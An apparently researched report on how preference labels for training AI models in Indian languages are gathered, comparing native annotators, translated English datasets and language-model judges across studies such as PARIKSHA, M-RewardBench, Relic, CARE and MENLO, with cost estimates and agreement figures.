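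With NVIDIA's original vocabulary, a Malayalam word takes 2.4 times as many tokens as a Hindi word. The gap is smaller for text with the same meaning, because one Malayalam word often expresses what takes several words in Hindi. For Evon, the combination of language and script that takes the most tokens per word is Tamil in Latin letters, at nearly six, and many people type Tamil that way in messages.

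These differences hardly affect the price of labels. A 50-word prompt and two 300-word answers come to about 1,300 tokens in Hindi and 3,200 in Malayalam with the original vocabulary. At 10 rupees per million tokens, processing the Malayalam pair costs about 2 paise more. If all of Evon's pairs were in Malayalam instead of Hindi, the total cost would be about $20 higher.

Extra tokens raise the cost of training and of daily use, where a model processes billions of them. But these costs are the same whether a Tamil speaker or Gemini Flash chose the better answer in a Tamil training pair. Needing more tokens per word may discourage builders from working in Indian languages at all, but it doesn't give them a reason to prefer synthetic labels to native ones.

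### The builders' reasons, and some they do not give

| Source | Who or what judged | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | Gemini Flash | None for using a model |
| *Pragyaan* | Unclear; people edited the text | Efficiency, reliability and quality |
| Sarvam AI, on Sarvam-M | Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a scorer trained on its grades | Existing scorers were inaccurate |
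| *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* | Qwen | Clean, safe and useful data |
| Wang and colleagues | People | Limits on the accuracy and permitted use of GPT-4's labels |

The builders talk about efficiency and quality rather than the price of annotation. Their silence about price is weak evidence that it did not matter, since few companies would advertise that they chose the cheapest data and "efficiency" can include cost as well as time and convenience.

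Speed is a plausible reason to use synthetic preferences, apart from price. At Karya's pace on *PARIKSHA*, about 430 judgments a day per language, Gnani's four languages would yield about 1,700 labels a day. Labeling each pair once would take eight weeks, and labeling each three times would take nearly six months. Karya could hire more people, but a model could probably do the work in a day or two. Delay also makes the labels less useful, because the chat model keeps changing and stops producing answers like the ones being compared.

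A shortage of speakers is a poor explanation for Evon, because its four languages have over 700 million native speakers and vendors recruit in all of them. It is a better explanation for a benchmark that Sarvam AI built for its later models. Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into all 22 scheduled languages, in both native and Latin scripts, and had Gemini 3 compare its models' answers to the resulting 4,840 prompts with those of rival models. Sarvam trained a model on 12 trillion tokens, so it can afford to have native speakers judge one pair of answers per prompt. For each rival model, that would cost about $520 at *PARIKSHA*'s rate, or $3,000 at $7.50 an hour.

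Finding people to do the annotation would be harder. The 22 languages include Bodo, Dogri and Manipuri, for which vendors don't seem to advertise annotation work. Sarvam AI says that judging hard questions directly in languages with little data can be inconsistent, so it gave Gemini reference answers in English. A builder who thinks native speakers' judgments are noisier than a model's would choose the model even if both cost the same.

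Earlier datasets give some reason to trust machine labels. Wang and colleagues write that early preference datasets relied on volunteers or crowd workers with few checks, and that later ones improved on them by using GPT-4 as the annotator. NVIDIA returned to human annotators, but with stricter entry requirements, training and reviews. A small company might doubt that it could run such a project well, and might reasonably prefer Gemini's labels to those of badly managed annotators.

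Management effort may be the most underrated of these explanations. NVIDIA's project involved two vendors and more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Gnani would have needed people who could test and supervise annotators in four languages, and guidelines that all of them understood. Most of this work comes before the first label, so it takes the most effort per label on small orders. An economist would count this effort as part of the price, and in that broad sense price explains a great deal, but paying annotators less would not reduce it.

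Krutrim had already made much of this effort for its team of editors. Someone who has just edited two responses to the same prompt could choose the better one in a few seconds, so if Krutrim's editors worked on both, collecting native preferences would have added little to its costs. The difficulty of writing 100,000 examples from scratch seems to explain Krutrim's reliance on machine drafts better than the price of choosing between responses does.

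Checkable rewards reduce the need for preferences of any kind. Sarvam-M and the released Evon used these rewards for reinforcement learning, but so do models trained mainly in English, where annotators are plentiful, so the popularity of these rewards is not a response to prices in India. Builders who use them may still have less money and attention for native preferences, since a mathematics score is easier to improve and advertise than natural Tamil.

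Unlike price, licence terms push model builders away from machine labels if they plan to publish them. OpenAI's terms can restrict the commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 has labeled, and NVIDIA wanted to release a dataset that companies could use freely. It even replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in the conversations with text from other models. Gnani never released its judge, so it had less reason to worry about how others might use it.

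### Native work that builders still buy

Builders do pay Indian experts to help test models. In November 2025 OpenAI published IndQA, a benchmark of 2,278 questions in 12 languages (including English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English) about Indian culture and everyday life. 261 experts from across India wrote the questions in their own languages, along with criteria for a good answer, and a model checks each answer against those criteria. Krutrim also had people grade anonymous answers in eight languages to evaluate Krutrim-2.

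Volume is probably part of the explanation. A benchmark needs a few thousand questions, while a preference dataset may need a hundred thousand labels, so the same price per item matters much more for training. But *PARIKSHA* collected 90,000 human judgments, close to one for each of Evon's pairs, and at 10 rupees each the workers earned about 900,000 rupees, or $9,700. A start-up may not have had the support that Microsoft and Karya gave the project, but many companies could clearly afford native judgments on the scale of Evon's dataset.

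Another explanation is that builders prefer work from native speakers that they can reuse. OpenAI can use the criteria in IndQA for every model it tests. The language experts who oversaw Sarvam AI's translation models influenced about 1.2 million training examples, far more than they could have written or judged themselves. A reward model similarly applies native speakers' preferences to new answers, but the benefit is harder to predict, and few builders have measured it in Indian languages.

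BharatGen's tuning data came to about a million examples. Having a person check each one at 10 rupees would cost about $107,500 and take 83,000 hours, and the team also had to score the examples it rejected. At that scale, native speakers would be too expensive and too slow to judge every item, though they could still check a sample.

Price is least convincing as a reason for skipping small checks. Gnani reports that it has not tested its judge against human preferences in Indian languages. Three native-speaker labels for each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $320 at *PARIKSHA*'s rate, or $1,900 at $7.50 an hour. Even if a vendor charged three times the higher figure, the check would cost less than 4% of Evon's estimated computing bill. The effort of setting up four small teams seems a likelier obstacle, or Gnani may have given low priority to a model it was not going to release.

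## What is lost when preferences are translated from English?

Translating an English preference dataset can give a model developer human preference labels for little more than the cost of translation. But the annotators read the English text, so a label is correct for the Hindi text only if the answer they preferred is still the better one after translation.

### How a correct label becomes wrong

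Translation can change how good an answer sounds, and it may change one answer more than the other. In Bradley–Terry scores, the gap between two answers after translation into Hindi is

$$r_{\text{Hindi}}(A) - r_{\text{Hindi}}(B) = \big(r_{\text{English}}(A) - r_{\text{English}}(B)\big) + (t_A - t_B)$$

where *t*_A and *t*_B are the changes that translation makes to each answer's score. If both answers become equally stiff, the changes cancel and the label is still correct. If the preferred answer suffers more, the gap shrinks and may reverse.

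Suppose English and Hindi speakers have the same taste, and 73% of English speakers prefer answer A to answer B, which means a score difference of 1. If translation lowers A's score by 1.5 and leaves B's unchanged, the difference becomes −0.5, and only about 38% of Hindi speakers would prefer A. If 95% of English speakers had preferred A, about 81% of Hindi speakers would still prefer it after the same drop. Translation is therefore most likely to reverse preferences between close pairs, which are probably common in training data.

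For example, a user might want a text message telling his grandmother he will be late for dinner. The table shows two possible answers, each with a literal Hindi translation.

| Answer | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hey Grandma, running late. You go ahead and eat. Love you! | हे दादी, देर हो रही है। तुम आगे बढ़ो और खाओ। तुमसे प्यार करता हूँ! |
| B | Grandma, I will be late. Please have your dinner. | दादी, मुझे देर हो जाएगी। आप खाना खा लीजिए। |

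Most English speakers would probably pick A because it is warmer. In Hindi, हे sounds like "hey" but belongs in prayers, आगे बढ़ो is a command to the grandmother to move forward, and तुमसे प्यार करता हूँ is what a man might say to his girlfriend. Answer B has improved because it uses लीजिए, the polite verb form many grandsons would use. Most Hindi speakers would probably pick B, but the dataset still lists A as preferred.

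A good current translation system would avoid most of these mistakes, but it would still have to translate "you" as either the familiar तुम or the respectful आप, and the English text doesn't indicate which is right. A reviewer who checks only for accuracy might accept either.

Translation can also repair a bad answer. An annotator may reject an English answer for its spelling mistakes and clumsy grammar, but a translation system will often turn it into clean Hindi. The translated pair keeps the label without the errors that led to it, so the reward model is fitted to some other difference between the answers, such as their length.

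The English pair lacks some of what Hindi speakers care about. "He" and "she" show neither respect nor disrespect, while Hindi and Bengali speakers express both through pronouns and verbs. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) asked annotators whether they would use honorific forms for the subjects of 100 Wikipedia articles if they were writing for a general audience. Agreement was 0.75 among the Hindi annotators and 0.60 among the Bengali ones, so native speakers evidently share much of this judgment. If a translation system uses the same respectful form in both answers, a reward model learns nothing from the pair about when that form is appropriate.

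Some prompts also stop making sense when translated. When Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated a test of reward models into 23 languages for *M-REWARDBENCH*, they removed prompts that depend on English. One was a request for two words that rhyme with "moon". The preferred answer was "soon" and "loon", whose Hindi equivalents don't rhyme with चाँद (moon). Others were requests for corrections to English grammar or help with Excel functions. Removing such prompts keeps nonsense out of the dataset, but it doesn't add the questions that Hindi speakers would ask instead, such as how to correct a name on a ration card.

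Translated answers may also differ from what a chat model writes in Hindi. In *Community Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that all 21 models they tested leaned toward secular and individualist values in English, but that some gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi. Training only on translated English answers may give a reward model few comparisons between answers of that kind.

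### How reward models do on translated pairs

M-RewardBench measures how well a reward model picks the better of two answers after translation. Gureja and colleagues took 2,869 of the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, an English test, and translated them with Google Translate. The pairs cover chat, harder chat questions, safety, and reasoning, which includes mathematics and code. A model gets a pair right if it scores the preferred answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. Hindi is the only Indian language among the 23 in the benchmark, which counts Chinese twice because it has two scripts.

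Chat models used as judges scored about 3 points lower on average in the other languages than in English. Reward models and DPO-trained models dropped more than 8 points, and the worst model of each type dropped more than 13. The next table compares Hindi with Spanish, another translated language.

| Model | Type | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Model judge | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o | Model judge | 81.9% | 79.3% |
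| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 79.8% | 72.9% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Reward model | 74.8% | 56.3% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit DPO score | 72.1% | 59.4% |
| Average of 23 models | All types | 70.4% | 64.7% |

The Tülu 2.5 reward model judged preferences reasonably well in Spanish but barely better than chance in Hindi. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.5 points lower in Hindi than in Spanish. The most likely reason is that the weaker models had been trained on little Hindi text before preference training.

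The fall was smallest in reasoning, where the ten best models lost 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 in chat and 6.0 in safety. Translating a sum doesn't change whether it is correct, but the quality of a chat answer depends more on its wording. Many models also preferred one answer in English and the other answer to the same question in Indonesian, most often in chat.

Newer models do much better. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) measured 88.2% across the 23 languages for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. Skywork trained it on English preferences but started from a multilingual model. Its scores average 90.7% in six western European languages, which leaves an average of about 87.3% for the other 17, including Hindi. The gap between languages is now a few points, down from the 18 between Spanish and Hindi for Tülu 2.5.

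Part of any gap comes from how the test was translated. Gureja and colleagues also translated the pairs with NLLB, a weaker system from Meta, and tested ten models on both versions. The models scored 1 to 3 points higher on the Google translations. Since the models were the same, the lower scores reflect damage to the pairs. Better translations might raise scores further, but the team did not test human translations.

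### Do native speakers agree with the English labels?

Gureja and colleagues showed native speakers a sample of the translated pairs, with the answers in random order, and asked which they preferred. They did this before and after cleaning the dataset.

| Language | Agreement with English label before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

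The second column of figures is partly the result of discussion with the annotators. The team attributed most disagreements to annotator error, typically on safety questions where the annotator chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. After discussing these cases with the annotators, it updated the labels to fit what the test was meant to measure. That is a sensible way to build a safety test, but the first figure is more useful as a measure of what Hindi speakers prefer. By that figure, about one label in six did not match the annotator's choice.

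Translation probably caused only some of those mismatches. Spanish had the lowest agreement at first, although machine translation into Spanish is very good. English speakers would also have disagreed with some of the labels, but no comparable group of them judged the original pairs, so 16% is closer to an upper limit on translation's effect in this sample than an estimate of it.

A smaller study suggests the same thing. Team members who were native or expert speakers of Indonesian and Spanish judged 50 random pairs. In one of the Indonesian disagreements they published, the question is about the effects of deliberately taking many sleeping pills. One answer is a refusal to discuss it, and the other warns of serious complications and even death. People who read the two answers in English could easily disagree about which is better too.

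Translation errors may reverse more labels in training data than in this test. RewardBench uses hand-checked pairs, so the better answer is probably clearer than in an ordinary preference dataset. The same errors would reverse more labels where the answers are closer in quality.

### Is it better to leave the data in English?

If translation damages labels, a builder might do better to train a multilingual model on the original English pairs and rely on it to apply what it learns to other languages. To test this, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, translated 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on each version, starting from two small multilingual models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, and tested them on translated RewardBench pairs.

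The English-trained reward models scored higher on average in all four languages. The table shows their lead in percentage points, first across all four categories and then with the reasoning category excluded.

| Test language | Llama, all | Llama, without reasoning | Qwen, all | Qwen, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
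| Korean | +4.3 | +1.4 | +4.3 | +1.7 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | −2.8 | +2.8 | −1.8 |

In Korean and Chinese, most of the English-trained models' lead comes from reasoning, where they were 12 to 27 points ahead. In ordinary Chinese chat, the models trained on translated data were ahead by 14 points with Llama and 11 with Qwen. For a company that wants a Tamil chatbot to sound natural, the Chinese chat result is probably more relevant than the averages.

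Hong and colleagues attribute the English advantage to how training changes a model's internal representations. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how similar its representations were across those languages. English training kept the representations closest to the original model's, while Korean training made them most alike across languages. A model that distinguishes less between languages presumably has less information to use when it judges an answer. This explanation fits the scores, but all the Korean training data was machine-translated, so either the language or the translation could be responsible.

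For the same reason, the experiment provides evidence against translating preferences but little evidence about native ones. No Korean speaker labeled any of the Korean training pairs, so a reward model trained on native Korean preferences might have beaten both of the others or neither.

The team then used the reward models to tune a chat model, Qwen2.5 7B. It wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, the reward models scored them, and DPO trained it on the best and worst. The reward models trained on English data gave results at least as good as those trained on translated data in every language, with a tie in Chinese. The answers used in this tuning were not translated, because the chat model wrote them directly in the target language.

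*CroCo* provides evidence for translating only the prompts. The team translated 20,000 English examples into six European languages. Training a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate the translated answers lowered its scores on standard language tests by up to 7.6 points. When the model instead wrote 64 answers of its own to each prompt and learned from the Skywork reward model's choices among them, scores mostly held steady or rose slightly. In four of the six languages, this worked better than training on only English prompts and answers, but the advantage was less than half a point except in Italian. All six languages use the Latin alphabet, and a model graded the open-ended answers, so the result is weak evidence about Tamil.

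### Why a translated test can't settle the matter

Hong's team translated both the training data and the test, and kept the English labels for both. Suppose translation reverses which response native speakers prefer in 10% of the test pairs. A reward model that agreed with native speakers on every pair would score 90%, while one that ignored how the translation sounds and always reproduced the English label would score 100%.

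More generally, if a reward model matches native speakers on a share *a* of pairs, and translation reverses a share *f* of the labels, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f$$

provided its mistakes have nothing to do with the reversals. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 74% with one label in ten reversed. Noise of this kind lowers every model's score but keeps them in the same order. The order can change when one model's mistakes follow the English labels, which is what English training might produce. An English-trained model could therefore win the test and still be worse at predicting what Hindi speakers choose.

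A translated test also cannot show whether a reward model recognizes natural writing, because both answers in each pair are translations. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o tended to favor machine-translated text over human writing, most strongly in languages with little data. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) reports a similar tendency in smaller models. A reward model with this bias could do well on M-RewardBench and then reward stiff Hindi in training.

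Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If a reward model can't distinguish a safe answer from a dangerous one in careful translation, it probably can't in native text either.

### *Relic* and four smaller languages

*Relic* found that a reward model's preference for the better answer in English can be lost in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. In one example, where a user asks how to hotwire a car, a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored the safe answer higher than the unsafe one in English and Hindi. In Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 against −3.64 for the safe one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores imply that only 23% of people would prefer the safe answer.

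The *Relic* team did not retrain the reward models. It gave them worked examples to read before each answer, in four steps:

1. A program compares the small language with nine larger Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, and selects the closest.
2. For each training item in the small language, a search model finds 25 similar good answers and 25 similar bad ones in the larger language, which make 625 possible good–bad pairs.
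3. The reward model tries each pair as an example. The best pair is the one that most raises its score for a good answer or lowers it for a bad one.
4. The search model learns to rank that pair first, so that it can choose examples for new questions.

The team had 1,000 training items in each small language, 5,000 in each larger one, and 700 test items per dataset. The next table gives the Skywork model's accuracy on translations of three English datasets, first without examples and then with *Relic*'s examples.

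| Language | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harm) | WebGPT (answers from web research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54% → 64% | 50% → 63% | 52% → 58% |
| Santali | 44% → 68% | 61% → 66% | 46% → 60% |
| Manipuri | 48% → 63% | 59% → 68% | 49% → 62% |
| Odia | 63% → 78% | 50% → 67% | 53% → 66% |

Without examples, accuracy averages 52%. A model guessing on 700 items would usually score between about 46% and 54%, so many of these scores are indistinguishable from guessing. Santali's 44% is too low to be guessing. Something in the unsafe answers consistently led the reward model to score them higher, and a chat model trained on its scores might become less safe in Santali.

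Odia is the most worrying case because it has far more speakers than the other three languages. On two of the three datasets, the English-trained reward model did little better than chance in Odia, though a builder might assume that a language of this size is safe to leave to such a model.

*Relic*'s examples raise average accuracy to 65%, which still leaves about one pair in three wrong. Random examples mostly didn't help. In a separate comparison on the safety data, a search model that looked only for relevant examples in the small language reached 58% on average. Either training it to find useful good–bad pairs or adding the larger languages raised this to 64%, and doing both raised it to 68%.

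Some of the gain may be specific to the test. The search model was trained on items from the same datasets as the test items, and the same system translated both, so the model could have learned that system's translation patterns as well as features of Bodo. The translations were reviewed only for linguistic accuracy, so translation may also have reversed some of the test's labels.

The method would also work with native examples. Native preferences are much easier to collect in Hindi or Bengali than in Santali, and the search model could use them when it judges Santali answers. *Relic* also used translations from English for its examples in the larger languages, so it did not show whether native ones would help more.

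### Native datasets in other languages

*IndoPref* describes a test made without translation. Native Indonesian speakers wrote or adapted 522 prompts on subjects from mathematics to creative writing, and five models answered each. Two groups of annotators rated every answer for relevance and fluency. The ratings produced 4,099 of a possible 5,220 pairs, and the rest were presumably ties.

The best model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human preference on 74.3% of these pairs. A Skywork reward model from the same series as the one in *CroCo* matched 71.7%. On M-RewardBench's translated Indonesian pairs, the much older GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.9%. The gap of about ten points could come entirely from the difficulty of the pairs, because *IndoPref* compares answers from five competent models, while RewardBench's pairs tend to have a clearer winner. It could also mean that translated tests make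 reward models look better than they are. Separating the two explanations would require native and translated pairs of equal difficulty.

*CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison because it trained the same chat models on native and on translated preferences. Native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese rated answers to questions about their cultures from 1 to 10, and the team used the best and worst answers for DPO. For comparison, it tuned the models on translations of two general English datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, whose preferences were synthetic. It also used the native Chinese and Japanese pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3.

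GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to new cultural questions against a human answer. The Chinese results are the most complete:

| Training data (Chinese) | Source of the preferences | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic, then translated | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| OpenOrca | Synthetic, then translated | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
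| HelpSteer3 | Native, general topics | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| *CARE* | Native, cultural topics | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

Across the three languages, *CARE* beat the translated datasets in 19 of 20 comparisons, often with far fewer pairs. For Japanese, it had 757 training questions, compared with 12,900 pairs from OpenOrca. This is weaker evidence for native preferences than it looks, because HelpSteer3 is also native, and in Chinese it did worse than translated UltraFeedback for three of the four models. If translation were the main problem, HelpSteer3 should have done better.

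*CARE*'s lead probably owes more to the subject of its questions than to the language of its labels. The test consisted of cultural questions, and only *CARE* had trained the models on them. Subject and language are hard to separate in practice, though, because a translated English dataset will contain few questions about Chinese etiquette. A builder who wants preferences on local customs has to start with people who know those customs.

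*CARE* also suggests that native preferences help little when a model lacks knowledge of the culture. Mistral 7B, which had little knowledge of any of the three cultures, gained less than 0.3 points from native preferences in every language. Such preferences may also do little for models with little knowledge of Santali or Bodo.

### How far this carries over to Indian languages

Hindi is probably close enough to Chinese and Korean for Hong's results to be a reasonable guide. Multilingual models have been trained on a lot of Hindi, and recent English-trained reward models should usually distinguish good answers from bad ones in translated Hindi. No translated test measures how well they judge politeness or everyday wording.

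There is less evidence for the languages between Hindi and Odia in size. M-RewardBench, *CroCo* and Hong's study have no test scores for Bengali, Marathi, Telugu or Tamil, and *Relic* used these languages only as a source of examples. Bengali and Tamil have more text online than Odia, so reward models probably do better in them. But Odia has about half as many speakers as Tamil, and reward models still scored near chance in it on two datasets, so it is risky to assume that they work well in a language because it has many speakers.

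Researchers could run a fairer comparison in Hindi with existing data. *Community Alignment* contains choices that people in India made between Hindi answers, and choices that Americans made between English ones. Researchers could train one reward model on the Hindi choices, a second on an equal number of the American choices translated into Hindi, and a third on the same American choices in English. Testing all three on held-out Hindi choices would show how much is lost by using translated labels, at least for the mostly young and educated Indians who took part.

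## Can a language model stand in for native judges?

A model can compare two Hindi answers directly, so synthetic preferences avoid the damage that translation does to labels. But because no Hindi speaker makes the choice, the labels are only as good as the model's ability to pick the answer that native speakers would pick. Researchers have checked this ability in about half of India's scheduled languages.

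### GPT-4 and Karya's annotators in 2024

*PARIKSHA* was the first large check. Watts and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the same 21,690 comparisons as the annotators, with similar instructions, and grade 2,880 single answers that the annotators had also graded. The table shows kappa for both tasks.

| Task and prompts | People with each other | GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, all | 0.54 | 0.49 |
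| Comparisons, cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Comparisons, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Grades, all | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Grades, cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Grades, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

When comparing pairs of answers on health and finance, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. It did much worse at grading single answers, where a judge has to spot grammatical mistakes without a second answer for comparison. Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 often missed invented facts and was worse than people at noticing grammatical mistakes in Indian languages, so its grades were too generous.

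A developer who wants preference pairs from a model should ask it to compare answers rather than grade each one separately. For Sarvam-M, Sarvam AI trained a scorer on grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro. This may be the weaker method, unless the company gave Gemini all the answers to a prompt together.

The averages hide large differences between languages. When comparing responses, GPT-4 had very low agreement with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. When grading them, it did worst in Bengali and Odia. Bengali and Marathi have more native speakers in India than any language except Hindi, so GPT-4 can be a poor judge even in widely spoken languages.

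GPT-4 also declared fewer ties than people did. When the annotators' grades showed that both answers contained invented facts, GPT-4 chose a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. Ties add nothing to a training set, so GPT-4 would produce more training pairs from these comparisons, all with an invented fact in the preferred answer.

### Why rankings can agree when labels do not

Watts and colleagues ranked the chat models twice, once from the annotators' choices and once from GPT-4's. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.76, meaning the two rankings put about 88% of model pairs in the same order. In Marathi, tau was 0.82, even though GPT-4 seldom agreed with people on individual comparisons.

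Averaging explains most of this. Suppose annotators prefer one model's answers in 65% of its comparisons, and GPT-4 picks the wrong winner a quarter of the time, at random. GPT-4 would then choose that model in 57.5% of its comparisons. Each Hindi model was in 380 comparisons, enough for GPT-4 to place it in the upper half almost every time.

Averaging many judgments does not remove consistent mistakes. GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did, the largest rise among 11 models. The models also differed greatly in quality. A judge needs little skill to rank GPT-4o above a model that writes incoherent text, and ranking five good current models would be a harder test.

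A company choosing a model can rely on such averages, but a company building a preference dataset uses each label separately. Random errors in the labels can average out when a model trains on thousands of pairs, but training does not remove a bias that affects all the labels, such as favoring the more confident of two fabricated answers.

### Newer judges agree mostly with each other

GPT-4 is an old model, so its results are weak evidence about current judges. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B grade some of the same answers. They used the 1,182 answers in eight languages that three annotators had finished grading, from 300 in Hindi down to 60 in Odia. The next table shows average correlations between the grades, including GPT-4's. A correlation of 1 means two sets of grades rise and fall together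 perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What they graded | Two people | Two judges | One judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Invented facts | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Doing what the prompt asked | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

The model judges came close to replacing a person when assessing whether an answer did what the prompt asked. When assessing language quality, they agreed with each other as much as people did, but their standard for good language was different. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that developers train these models on overlapping text with similar methods, which would lead the models to miss the same problems. If so, using a panel of several judges doesn't help much. The team found that averaging more judges brought the result closer to the judges' consensus, not the annotators'.

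The team also shows that a judge appears to agree more with people when it is compared with their average grade than with one person's. On grades for doing what the prompt asked, a judge's correlation rises from 0.418 with one person to 0.519 with the average of three, higher than the 0.474 between two people. An average is steadier than one person's grade and therefore easier to match. GPT-4's kappa of 0.49 in *PARIKSHA* had the same advantage, because it measured agreement with the annotators' combined verdict. The true gap between GPT-4 and a human annotator in 2024 was probably wider than the table suggests.

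Preferences on health questions gave the worst result. For Samiksha, the follow-up to *PARIKSHA*, people compared 2,430 pairs of answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Model judges had an average kappa of 0.445 with each other but only 0.128 with people. Of these tests, this one is closest to using newer judges to label training data, but the dataset merges its annotators' choices into a single label, so we don't know how well they agreed with each other. If people also disagreed widely about these answers, even a perfect judge would have had a low score.

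Training the judges on human labels helped only slightly. Mukherjee and colleagues tuned three open models, including Sarvam-M, on labels from the health project, and the average correlation with people's grades rose from 0.08 to 0.13. One trained model reached 0.18 when it was also given examples that people had graded. Before training, the models gave most answers similar grades. Afterwards they used the full range, but they still mostly gave high grades to different answers than people did.

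### Safety labels and refusals

Ethical concerns about asking people to judge unsafe answers are a good reason to want a model judge. Watts and colleagues had GPT-4 alone judge toxic Hindi text for this reason.

GPT-4o can stand in for native judges fairly well. For *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), native speakers translated 500 English prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health into 12 Indian languages. Ten models wrote 60,000 answers, and GPT-4o labeled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labeled 3,000 of the answers. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators averaged a kappa of about 0.64, close to the 0.67 among the annotators themselves.

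Agreement (kappa) was highest in Hindi (0.69) and Bengali (0.67) and lowest in Punjabi (0.60) and Nepali (0.57). With only about 250 answers per language, gaps of a few hundredths could be due to chance. Agreement varied about as much by subject as by language, from 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.61 for gender and caste discrimination and 0.56 for deliberately tricky prompts.

In a separate sample of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the model judge had labeled 33 unsafe answers "safe" and 15 harmless ones "unsafe". A judge that misses harm twice as often as it raises a false alarm would be a poor choice for safety training. The human labels have a weakness too, because the guidelines let annotators use Google Translate and some may have judged an English translation of the answer.

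Deciding whether a model refused a request should be easier than deciding whether its answer was safe. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to label refusals, and a native speaker reviewed 320 of the labels in each language. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 in Hindi, 0.87 in Bengali and 0.85 in Tamil, but only 0.56 in Telugu. In all 68 Telugu disagreements, Gemma labeled an answer a refusal and the reviewer judged that it complied with the request. Four of the 16 prompts accounted for 46 of these disagreements, and Gemma and the reviewer agreed about 91% of the time on the other 12.

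This problem did not show up when OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna labeled a larger sample of Telugu answers. It agreed with Gemma on 93.9% of them, about the same as in the other languages. If the reviewer was right, both models probably made the same mistake. The reviewer may have been wrong, though, and a second Telugu speaker could settle that.

Companies that try to save money by having people check only the items on which two models disagree would have missed most of the disputed Telugu labels, which a random sample would have found.

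### Can a judge tell what sounds native?

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges on a task closer to the work native annotators are hired to do. The team at Meta collected 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, including Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin letters, Gujarati, Marathi and Indian English. Native speakers adapted English prompts to their own region. At least three annotators graded both answers from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher grade counted as the preferred one.

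GPT-4.1 was the best of eight untrained judges. Its result (A, B or a tie) matched the annotators' on 59% of the test pairs when it graded the two answers together, but on only 42% when it graded them separately. This supports what Watts and colleagues found about single answers.

The model matched people on 69% of pairs for general tone, 66% for local tone and 60% for fluency, but only 38% for local facts. A prompt about local facts might ask what a guest could do to help a family prepare for a festival, and what each task symbolizes. With three possible results, 38% is hardly better than guessing, and none of the other untrained judges did much better.

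Whitehouse and colleagues then trained model judges on about 4,400 of the pairs. The table shows how often Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, agreed with people before and after training.

| Language variety | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 59.4% | 71.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 62.5% | 64.1% |
| Gujarati | 67.6% | 62.2% |
| Marathi | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Indian English | 51.3% | 43.6% |
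| Bengali (Bangladesh) | 36.7% | 41.4% |
| Urdu (Pakistan) | 66.7% | 64.1% |
| Nepali (Nepal) | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| All 47 varieties | 56.3% | 61.1% |

Most rows use fewer than 40 pairs, so each figure could be off by about 15 points either way. The improvement in Hindi and the decline in Gujarati may both be due to chance. Bengali's low score is consistent with GPT-4's poor results in *PARIKSHA*, but Indian English scores nearly as low, so an unfamiliar script cannot fully explain it. The pairs in some varieties may have been closer in quality.

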